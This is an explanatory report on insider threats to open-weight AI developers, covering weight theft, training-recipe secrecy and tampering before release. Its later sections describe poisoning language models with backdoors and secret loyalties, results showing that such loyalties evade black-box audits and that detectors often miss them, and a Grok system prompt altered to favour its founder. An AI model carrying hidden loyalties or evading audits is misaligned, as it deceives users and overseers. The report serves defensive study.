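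Nobody told the model to attack that organisation, so the incident was not an insider attack either, but an insider could use the same setup to attack one deliberately. An employee who wanted to break into a competitor's network would not have to steal Muse Spark. They would need an internet connection, permission to run a version with reduced refusals, and some confidence that nobody was watching. RAND's limits on outbound data would do little to stop them, because sending commands to a remote computer takes far less data than copying a model. The approval procedure that Blunt Rochester asked about would be a much greater obstacle, especially if the person who approves the test is not the one who runs it. It would also have to cover evaluators such as Irregular, which may be running a version that few of Meta's own employees can use.

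### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta published the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same day as the 70-billion and 8-billion ones. Zvi describes the two smaller models as distillations of the largest, and reports Meta's finding that they improved when it trained them on the largest model's output. Anyone else who wanted to train smaller models this way could download the largest one.

Meta did not repeat this with Llama 4. When it introduced the family in April 2025, it released two models, Scout and Maverick, and only "teased" a third, Behemoth, as *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* puts it. All three consist partly of specialised sub-networks, called experts, and use only some of them for each word or piece of a word (a token). The active parameters are the ones that do the work on a given token. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, gives these sizes:

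| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | Published them |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | Published them |
| Behemoth | 2 trillion | 288 billion | Held them back |

The model Meta kept was five times the size of the larger one it published and had 17 times as many active parameters. Lockwood says Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens with 32,000 GPUs and claimed that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

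Meta never released Behemoth. In May 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed the model first until June and then until "fall or later", because its engineers were struggling to improve it substantially. Meta had never publicly committed to a date. Later that year, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had delayed it because of disappointing results in internal tests. Testing reportedly stopped when Meta set up its new Superintelligence Lab, whose senior members discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model. Analytics India Magazine wrote that a release was unlikely anytime soon. Lockwood concludes that Meta aborted the model because it performed poorly.

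A Meta spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the company's position on open source had not changed and that it would keep releasing leading open models. The spokesperson added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically".

Whether Behemoth was worth stealing is less clear. Its makers found it disappointing, and it would have been expensive to run. But a model too expensive for everyday use may still be useful for training others. Zvi expected people to use the 405-billion-parameter Llama mainly to produce training data and distil smaller models. With enough hardware, someone with Behemoth's weights could have done the same with a model several times larger. Outsiders never had the chance to test Behemoth properly, so it is impossible to say how much better the results would have been than those from the public Llama models.

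Behemoth also shows why control over release matters to a developer. Meta announced the model, delayed it twice and then apparently abandoned it. If an employee had leaked the weights in May 2025, perhaps expecting Meta to publish them soon anyway, that expectation would have been wrong. Meta would have lost the option to cancel the release, and anyone could have checked its claims about the model. Some people would consider that scrutiny a benefit, but one employee would have overruled the company's decision not to allow it.

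Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom Zvi quotes, thought weights were easier to protect than code or ideas because the files are so large. At two bytes per weight, Behemoth would be four terabytes.

Behemoth's size would not necessarily have brought it under the laws and codes about guarding weights. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six computing operations per active parameter per token. That gives roughly 5 × 10^25 operations for Behemoth, well above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk but only half of California's threshold. (For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the rule gives 3.6 × 10^25, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported.) The estimate is rough, and it could be low because the token count is given only as "more than 30 trillion". Still, a developer could keep a model as large as Behemoth unreleased without having to tell California how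 it protects the weights from insiders.

### Do these weights stay valuable for long enough to matter?

A defender of the argument for dropping controls can accept all these examples and reply that the problem goes away on its own. Mistral published Large 4 within weeks, and the early copy of Llama 3.1 appeared only about a day before the official one. Mistral kept the weights of Medium 3 closed in May 2025 but released those of Medium 3.5 in April 2026. Models that developers never publish lose their value anyway as better ones appear. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks models by a combined score on many tests. The 405-billion-parameter Llama was second of 67 models at its release, but by mid-2026 it had dropped to 169th of 248. An elaborate system for guarding something that loses value so quickly may not be worth the effort.

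This is right about some files. When a developer has finished testing a model and set its release for a few days away, an early copy is worth little to a thief and its loss does little harm. Rodriguez put the general objection to Nevo, who said it depends on what the attacker wants. For a country trying to keep up economically, a stolen model loses value as new ones appear, though he thought the theft might still put the country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He was more concerned about someone who wants to do something terrible, because a model that can help with that can still help after the company has built a better one.

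Nevo's answer needs qualifying because the right comparison, as with the EU's exemption, is with the best downloadable model, judged here by how well it serves the attacker's purpose. Epoch AI's ranking is unsuitable for this because it includes closed models and combines many skills into one score. When companies release better closed models, a model can fall a hundred places without becoming any easier for an attacker to replace. The estimates that put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones are a better guide to how long an unusually capable model stays valuable to a thief. An unreleased model that is only slightly better than those already available to download would lose that value sooner.

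Someone who steals a model six months before its release has time to do damage, particularly in secret. Zuckerberg had argued that China would steal closed models anyway. Heim replied that a thief keeps a stolen model hidden and exploits it, whereas a public release gives the same knowledge to everyone, including defenders. If an employee passes a model to a criminal group in March and the developer publishes it in June, the group has had three months with a tool that its victims' security staff did not have. Publication ends that advantage but does not undo any damage already done.

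A company that keeps developing models also has unreleased weights to protect at almost any time, though each set may need protection for only a few months. Epoch AI gives a score of 121 to the Llama model that Meta published in April 2024 and 128 to the 405-billion-parameter model that it published in July, the same score as OpenAI's GPT-4o. At some point in those three months, Meta had a model on its own servers that would have scored 128, or nearly that, while its public weights scored 121. Once Meta published the stronger model, a thief had no reason to steal its weights, but a company that is still developing models soon has another set in training.

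## Training data, training methods and know-how

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still keep private the data, code and methods that produced them, along with what its staff learned through trial and error. It can reuse most of this for its next model.

Someone who downloads a model can learn a fair amount about its design, because the files must specify how its parts connect or nobody could run it. They show much less about how the developer trained it. Developers often keep these things back:

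- the data mix, meaning how much of the training text was code, mathematics, web pages and so on;
- the rules for filtering that text, such as which pages to drop as duplicates or rubbish;
- the environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes it likelier to repeat whatever scored well (an environment might be a faulty program plus the tests that a repair must pass);
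- reward models, which are separate models that score answers when no simple test can;
- the infrastructure code that spreads training over thousands of processors;
- records of experiments that failed.

Failed experiments are expensive to repeat. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the model from which it made R1, cost $5.6 million in computing, excluding earlier research and trial runs. RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites analysts who put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That hardware serves many projects, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a competitor who knew which of DeepSeek's ideas had failed could skip a good deal of work.

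### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers, shows how much of a training method outsiders can reconstruct from a published model. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper that named the reinforcement-learning algorithm and explained that the rewards depended on correct answers and correct format. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the attempts to reproduce the model and noted that DeepSeek had released neither the training data nor the detailed settings for the two main stages of post-training, fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum discussion *DeepSeek-R1* pointed out that the code for filtering the data and training on it was also missing, and called this the "secret sauce".

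Hugging Face started a project, *Open R1*, to "build the missing pieces of the R1 pipeline". According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), the project planned to reproduce first the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then the reinforcement learning, and finally the whole training sequence.

Outsiders did well at distillation. DeepSeek had trained its small models on 800,000 examples, apparently written by R1, and kept the examples private. But anyone could run R1, so other teams collected problems, had R1 solve them, threw out the wrong answers and trained small models on the rest. Zhang and colleagues compiled the results. Some appear below, as percentage scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students.

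| Project | Training examples | Score with 7 billion parameters | Score with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled models | 800,000 | 55.5 | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | – | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | – | 73.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 31.3 | 68.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.0 | 63.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | – | 57.1 |

At 32 billion parameters, two projects matched DeepSeek, one with a tenth of the examples. At 7 billion, no other project in the survey came close, and the best outside score was 36.7, from Open R1. The comparison is rough because the teams started from different versions of the underlying model. Some scores may also be too high, because only the reports on Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly described proper checks that the training data did not contain the test questions.

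Reinforcement learning was harder to judge. R1 has 671 billion parameters, while the replications that Zhang and colleagues compared used models with 32 billion or fewer, and several started from models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. The teams behind them learned a lot about which algorithms and rewards work on small models, but none repeated DeepSeek's reinforcement learning at full size. The survey, which describes the position in May 2025, can't show whether the missing recipe or the cost of the hardware stopped them.

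The missing data also limited what researchers could learn about the model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) studied R1's chains of reasoning, which can look strikingly human. It warned that DeepSeek had probably filtered the training examples heavily and then corrected some of them, by hand or by other means, to produce certain patterns. Without the examples, outside researchers could not tell how far these patterns had emerged without such curation.

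Keeping DeepSeek's 800,000 examples private did little to prevent others from distilling R1, since anyone could use the published model to generate similar ones. Insider controls can still protect the data and environments that produced R1, which no one can regenerate just by asking R1 questions. DeepSeek could also use those again for a later model, whether or not it published that one.

### RAND's report on algorithmic insights

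RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or similar qualities. It sorts them into three groups: those that improve a model before or during its main training run, such as a better way of cleaning data; those that improve it in post-training; and those that make a finished model cheaper to run or better at using what it has learned. The definition covers both an idea and the code that implements it, but excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. An insider could steal either a developer's secret method for filtering web pages or the filtered pages themselves, but only the method counts as an insight.

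These methods are valuable. The report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method can't be run but can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. A rival who had learned of it before publication could have made each later model more useful, but would still have needed data, engineers and many processors. A thief without these could sell the method to someone who had them.

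RAND lists 44 ways of stealing insights, in the same nine categories as in its study of weights:

- running unauthorised code;
- stealing credentials;
- breaking the access controls;
- going round the access controls;
- attacks specific to AI;
- working through people;
- surveillance and unexpected access to networks;
- physical intrusion;
- attacks through suppliers.

Thirty-eight of the 44 come from the earlier study. The six new ones are former employees, elicitation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

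Elicitation means steering a friendly conversation so that someone gives away more than they intend. AI researchers are easy targets because they like to discuss their work, often meet at conferences and may not know which details their employer considers secret. The experts RAND consulted thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit former employees, and they ranked attacks through people as the top concern overall. AI tools can also leak insights. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may suggest a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to open the file containing it.

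RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard. The attention mechanism behind nearly all current language models is simple enough to explain in a phone call, which someone else could overhear. An insight may also be in many places, such as source code, slides, chat messages and the heads of everyone who worked on it. For SL2, RAND advised keeping weights on servers and off laptops, but it doubts that any company could do the same with its insights, because researchers have to read, discuss and change them.

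It proposes compartmentalisation as the remedy, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The report sets out five insight security levels (ISLs), which build on the levels for weights and follow the same scheme.

| Level | Attackers | Some measures added for insights |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intrusions on important computers |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing only with teams that need to know; exit procedures for leavers |
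| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Compartments with codewords and their own secrecy agreements; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Leading state hacking groups | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; approval by two people; strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | The most capable states, at full effort | Isolated buildings; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

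In a hypothetical case from the report, Dr Chen chooses training data at an AI company and wants to know how her choices affect another team's secret, unusually cheap training recipe. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the other team's leader sends her a summary of the part she needs. At ISL3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and the system raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged anything. At ISL5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe.

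The experts agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Several with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential. Few disputed that the strictest measures would hinder research. The evidence also comes mainly from the people who would run the controls. Only one of the 20 experts in RAND's workshop had AI research listed as an area of expertise. The ratings are judgments about what attackers could do, and RAND did not try to measure how often anyone steals insights or how much the theft harms the victim.

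### The wrong kind of lock

Open-weight developers that keep their training recipes unpublished have good reason to worry about insiders. But controls on weight files do little to protect those recipes, so this worry is a weak justification for such controls.

Limits on outbound data, such as the one gigabyte a month in RAND's earlier example, show this most clearly. A complete training pipeline might run to 50,000 lines of code. At 40 characters a line, that is two megabytes, or 1/500 of a month's allowance. The 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's small models would take up about 16 gigabytes if they averaged 5,000 tokens each, or 16 months' allowance before compression. Some useful know-how fits in a sentence that a researcher could pass on in conversation. For instance, Bespoke Labs, which made Bespoke-Stratos, found that it could keep 73 per cent of its examples instead of 25 per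 cent by checking the mathematics answers with a small OpenAI model rather than fixed rules.

Other controls on weights fail to protect training methods for similar reasons. A list of the 20 people who may copy a model doesn't restrict the engineers who wrote the training code, and sealed processors don't protect a slide shown on a screen. The more general insider controls protect both weights and recipes. These include screening new staff, logging access to code and documents, and closing accounts promptly when people leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company may reasonably choose different security levels for the two, such as the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights. A developer that publishes every model soon after training might sensibly give its insights the higher level.

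Publishing weights can even make a stolen recipe more useful. RAND points out that post-training methods are often cheap enough for a small team to apply to a public base model. If Mistral's private security variant of Large 4 owes its skill to extra training, an employee who leaked the data and method would give outsiders most of what they needed to build something similar, because they could already download Large 4. If Large 4 were closed, they would first need to find a comparable model. Controls on the variant's weights, however strict, would not prevent such a leak.

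Whether the public should want developers to guard their recipes is a separate question, and RAND takes no position on which insights a company should keep secret. It says the spread of general improvements is commercially damaging for the company that loses them, but that the effect on society is highly contested. A method for cheaper training helps both honest researchers and criminals. The case for secrecy is stronger for something like a dataset that teaches a model to find and exploit security flaws.

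### When staff leave with secrets

Companies often turn to trade-secret law after an employee leaves. A dispute between xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and OpenAI shows that this may achieve little. xAI had published the weights of its first Grok model in 2024 but still had secrets to protect.

In August 2025, xAI sued a former employee for taking trade secrets, and a month later it sued OpenAI, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. xAI alleged that former staff had taken confidential information, including source code related to Grok, when they left for jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. She dismissed the amended version with prejudice on 15 June, so xAI cannot file it again.

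The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that the judge dismissed the case because xAI had failed to show that an engineer, Xuechen Li, disclosed its secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, or that OpenAI had induced him to take any. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former staff. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct. It did not establish that xAI's former employees had taken nothing, and it did not decide the separate suit against one of them.

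In a job presentation, a candidate can pass on insights without handing over a file. The old employer wasn't in the room, but has to prove what the candidate said and that the new employer knew it was secret. Copying files leaves better evidence because uploads can appear in a log. RAND cites a February 2025 US indictment of a Chinese national who allegedly uploaded proprietary technical information from the large American technology company where he worked, and then left to start his own company.

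Neither case was about downloading a finished model's weights, and two cases are too few to show how common such thefts are. But they suggest that a developer should not count on the courts to undo a leak. A court can award money or forbid a rival to use a method, but the rival's engineers will still know it.

### When the developer publishes the recipe too

The case for dropping insider controls is strongest when a developer makes fully open releases. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models with their training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders don't have to guess at the pipeline as they did with R1. An employee who copies any of this gains nothing that a stranger lacks, so premise 2 of the argument now applies to most of the recipe as well as to the weights. Nvidia comes close with its Nemotron models.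 It has published their training recipe and much of their data, which leaves only the rest of the data to guard.

Before each release, Ai2 still has an unfinished model, new datasets and results that nobody outside has seen. If an employee leaked these a month early, Ai2 would lose the chance to find mistakes and remove material it had no right to publish, but it would not lose a commercial lead it had meant to keep. The case for strict secrecy is therefore weak, unless the unfinished model can do something dangerous enough that Ai2 might decide not to release it.

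Some information has to stay private however open the developer wants to be. Any organisation that lets the public chat with its models may hold personal conversations and confidential material from partners. It also has passwords and signing keys. Test questions are another example, because a test loses much of its value when developers train on the answers. Zhang and colleagues report that several of the open datasets made to reproduce R1 contained part of MATH500, a widely used mathematics test. A developer that wants an accurate measure of its next model therefore has a reason to hide some questions, even from most of its own researchers.

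Know-how also remains in people's heads. Published code shows what Ai2 did, but perhaps not every idea its staff rejected or every sign an experienced engineer uses to recognise a failing run. A commercial developer may suffer when someone with this knowledge joins a rival, but an institute that wants others to be able to build models may count the same move as a success.

Publishing training data and code does not reduce the need to control who can change them. If an Ai2 employee quietly altered OLMo's training data or code before release, everyone who built on the model could inherit the change. Outsiders would be more likely to find it than a similar change to R1, because they could inspect OLMo's files, but someone would have to look in the right place.

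## Tampering by insiders before a model is published

Publishing a model's weights ends the need to keep them secret, since nobody has to steal a model that anyone can download. But the people who download it still depend on its integrity. The argument for dropping insider controls doesn't account for an insider who secretly alters the model before it is published and wants as many people as possible to download it.

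Publication may even make tampering more harmful. OpenAI could withdraw its faulty update to GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) explains why a developer can't do this with a published model. Some users run the model offline and may never hear of a corrected version. Others have trained it further, and a correction may not work on their copies. Quick repairs, such as brief extra training, are unreliable and sometimes only make the fault harder to detect. Retraining the model from scratch is the surest remedy, but the old copies would stay in circulation.

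Distillation can also pass an altered model's behaviour on to new models. A popular closed model may still have more users than an open one, so tampering with it could do as much damage while it lasted, but its developer can switch the model off on the day the fault is discovered.

### What an insider could change

Zingg and colleagues define a malicious insider as someone who works for an honest organisation, has privileged access to its training data, code or weights, and must get past its code reviews, audits and tests. One of their examples is an engineer who alters training data so that the model writes code with security flaws more often.

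A model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can add or change examples can change the behaviour. Outsiders can sometimes do this, because developers collect much of their text from the public web. *AI Integrity* reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that this text let users bypass the model's safeguards. But an outsider can't be sure that planted text will get through the developer's filters, whereas an insider may be able to read the filters. Most post-training data also comes from private sources that outsiders can't reach. *AI Integrity* suggests that companies check this data less carefully because they expect attacks to come from the web.

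An insider with access to the training code could change which examples the model sees, or weaken the filter that removes bad ones. Someone with access to the finished weights could swap them for a version altered elsewhere. Developers measure a model's error at each checkpoint, so they would easily notice the jump caused by crude damage to the weights, but a well-made substitute might not raise the error.

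An insider's simplest aim is sabotage, which makes a model slower or less capable and usually shows up in ordinary tests. Other insiders may want the model to serve their interests. They could give it a consistent political slant, though testers can find one fairly easily by asking many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because tests are unlikely to include the input that triggers it. A secret loyalty would be the hardest to find, because it would lead the model to favour a person or group in many situations without a trigger. For example, when a user asked for a summary of a proposed law, the model might play down whatever threatened that person or group, while giving honest help with everything else.

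A secret loyalty in a published model could reach companies and government offices that have no connection with the insider. According to *AI Integrity*, models as of June 2026 could not yet sustain the most sophisticated loyalties, which would require them to plan and avoid detection on their patron's behalf, but might soon be able to.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents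 into each model's training data. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to compromise the models, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. A share of 0.1 per cent would have been about 600 times as much.

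The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They gave Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that, when triggered, made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model did about as well on standard tests as one with no backdoor. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Developers should therefore count people at their suppliers as possible insiders.

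The experiments do not show that 250 documents would corrupt a commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first training run survives realistic post-training. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch languages weakened slowly as training on clean data continued. If this is true more generally, the last stages of training need the most protection, because little clean training follows them.

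More complex behaviour may also take more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) needed dozens of times as many examples to give a model a hidden loyalty as to give it a simple backdoor. That many examples are harder to hide from someone who checks the data, though perhaps not much harder for an engineer whose job is to assemble it.

### ByteDance and xAI

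Insiders have already interfered with AI systems, although the two best-known cases do not involve a hidden behaviour in a published model.

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern in August 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2024), and later sued him. ByteDance said in an internal notice, described by Marketing-Interactive, that he had attacked his own team's training runs in June and July by writing and changing code. He allegedly did so because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. People Matters reports further allegations that he altered colleagues' model weights and then attended the meetings where they tried to find the problem. It also reports that he repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

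ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology from a former intern (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). Some accounts put the damage above $10 million. ByteDance denied this and said the interference had not affected its commercial operations or its large language models, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*.

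If the allegations are true, an intern was able to change other people's work for weeks, and the company investigated only because training kept going wrong. Someone who added one subtle behaviour and left the rest of the model intact would have given colleagues much less reason to investigate.

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before each conversation. Grok then brought up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company admitted that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to IT-Online.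 It promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff responsible.

xAI had given the same kind of explanation in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out. That time, the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A reposted news report, *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, says that an engineering lead blamed a rogue employee and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out. The instruction favoured the company's own founder, which is roughly what a hidden loyalty might do, though much less subtly.

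Neither change altered Grok's weights. xAI could undo both changes quickly because it ran the chatbot itself and only had to edit some text. Publishing the prompts was also a sensible response, since anyone can spot a written instruction to ignore criticism of Musk, which nobody could do by reading a file of weights. But the failure of xAI's review process is relevant to weights too, because a rule that two people must approve a change protects little if one of them can make the change alone.

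### Can outsiders find what an insider has hidden?

Supporters of openness reasonably reply that anyone who downloads a model can look for faults in it, as with open-source software. The downloaded file doesn't change, so researchers can study it for as long as they need. If thousands of people can look for a hidden behaviour, one may find it, and an insider who expects this may not try to plant one.

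Tools for such searches are improving. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner for open-weight models that looks for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

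The scanner relies on poisoned models reproducing parts of their trigger when they generate text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a subtler, Harry Potter-related backdoor whose trigger is an obsessive tone rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it.

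Other methods have error rates that look small but matter in practice. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding a model's answers back to it as new questions. Across six open-weight models with backdoors, this found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds, compared with 0.83 per cent when the tester repeated the same prompt. In one of the six models, neither method found a trigger. The looping method also raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models, both on Llama 3.2. At that average rate, a clean model would have about a 29 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged in a 200-round test.

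Downloaders can also examine the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed a model and compares the result with clean models. The method flagged every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models whose training had used a different setting. A correction removed both false alarms. For one family of models, the threshold between clean and suspicious depended on a single clean model. A downloader may not know the developer's training settings or have good clean models for comparison.

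Work on models' internal activity has had good results under easier conditions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) distinguished prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the trigger was known beforehand. Some of the internal features that recognised the trigger did not control the resulting behaviour, although switching off certain other features suppressed it. Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger therefore does not guarantee a way to stop the behaviour.

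Most of this research concerns backdoors with a definite trigger. Lamerton and Roger looked at something closer to a hidden loyalty. They trained versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model, in three sizes, to favour one politician under narrow conditions. They then tested whether auditors who could only question the models would notice. The main results, which the researchers checked by hand, were:

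| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique |
|---|---|
| That the model might have a secret loyalty | 0% |
| What kind of conversation brought it out, but not whom it favoured | 0% |
| Whom it favoured, but not what brought it out | 17%, or 5 of 30 attempts |

An auditor could test one suspect after another, but there are too many possible beneficiaries and situations for an exhaustive search to be practical. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that look inside the model, so people who hold the weights might do better than these auditors. Zingg and colleagues found that existing detectors often miss poisoning that has no trigger, and they cite theoretical work showing that some backdoors would be undetectable even to someone with the weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which followed years of research for the US intelligence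 community, still describes detection and removal as difficult and recommends several layers of defence.

Checking the training data worked better in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. They had another AI model rate how worrying 100 training examples looked. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three examples with the highest rating was. These samples are tiny, and the first probably contained about a dozen poisoned examples, so most did not get the top rating. Still, finding one poisoned example may be enough to start an investigation.

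This result weakens the case for relying on outsiders, because a typical open-weight release leaves out the training data. Even when a developer publishes the data, there is far too much for anyone to read closely. Inspection by outsiders is therefore a useful addition to insider controls, especially when a developer publishes more. But it usually starts after release, when people may already be using an altered model.

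### What a hash proves

Developers often publish a file with its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. A developer can also sign the file with a secret key. Both let users check that they have the file the developer published, not an altered copy from a website that imitates the real one.

A matching hash does not prove that the developer trained the model honestly. If an insider poisoned the training data before release, the hash will still match, because the poisoned model is the one the developer published.

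A sceptic can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result with the published version bit by bit. Zingg and colleagues explain that this fails for large language models because few organisations can afford to repeat the training, and two runs with the same code and data usually produce different weights. They review several substitutes. Proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps records from training as evidence, is not robust enough. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a computation was correct, require too much computation. Verifiable training has worked for models with about a billion parameters, but whoever checks the result needs a lot of computing power.

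Attested training seems more promising. The developer trains the model inside a sealed part of the hardware, which produces a signed report containing hashes of the code, the data and the finished weights. Users must trust the maker of the chip instead of the developer. So far, researchers have demonstrated attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning. The public can check the whole report only if the developer has published the data and code as well as the weights.

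Even a perfect report would show only that certain code and data produced certain weights. If an insider had slipped poisoned examples into the data, the report would list the hash of that data but would not show that it was poisoned.

| What the insider alters | Would a hash reveal it? | Would attested training reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No | No, unless someone finds the bad examples |
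| Training code | No | Only if someone compares it with an approved version |
| Finished weights, before release | Only if the developer recorded the hash of the approved version | Yes |
| The file on the download page | Yes, if users have a hash that the insider could not change | Yes |

### Controls against tampering

The EU Code's tampering checks and California's SB 53, which mentions "modification", already address this danger, and *AI Integrity* gives a fuller list of controls. Most of these controls work without secrecy. For example, to protect a dataset from tampering, a developer must limit who can write to it but can let anyone read it. Measures against theft, such as RAND's limits on outbound data, don't prevent tampering, because an insider can change a model without taking any data out of the developer's systems.

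*AI Integrity* recommends keeping training data on storage that nobody can overwrite and rehashing it periodically to detect changes. At least two people should approve any change to a dataset or a data filter. Several people should also approve each release, after an independent check that the model being released is the one the company tested. For a company that publishes weights, that check is the last chance to stop a swapped file before outsiders copy it.

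Logs help investigators work out when a change happened and who made it. The developer can sign each checkpoint and record which data, settings and test results belong to it. Keeping a complete record of every training step would take an impractical amount of storage. *AI Integrity* also states that nobody has a good way to verify weights during training, because they change constantly and there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

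Data checks include recording where each piece of text came from and, if a model wrote it, which model. A developer can also plant examples that its filter should catch, to test whether anyone has weakened the filter. But filters alone are not enough. *AI Integrity* gives the example of a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents in a dataset of 100 trillion tokens. If an attack needs 250 documents to get through, the attacker would have to insert 250,000, still only about 0.0003 per cent of the text. Some methods of poisoning also get past filters built specifically to detect them. Logs help in part, because 250,000 documents from one employee's account would be much easier to notice than 250.

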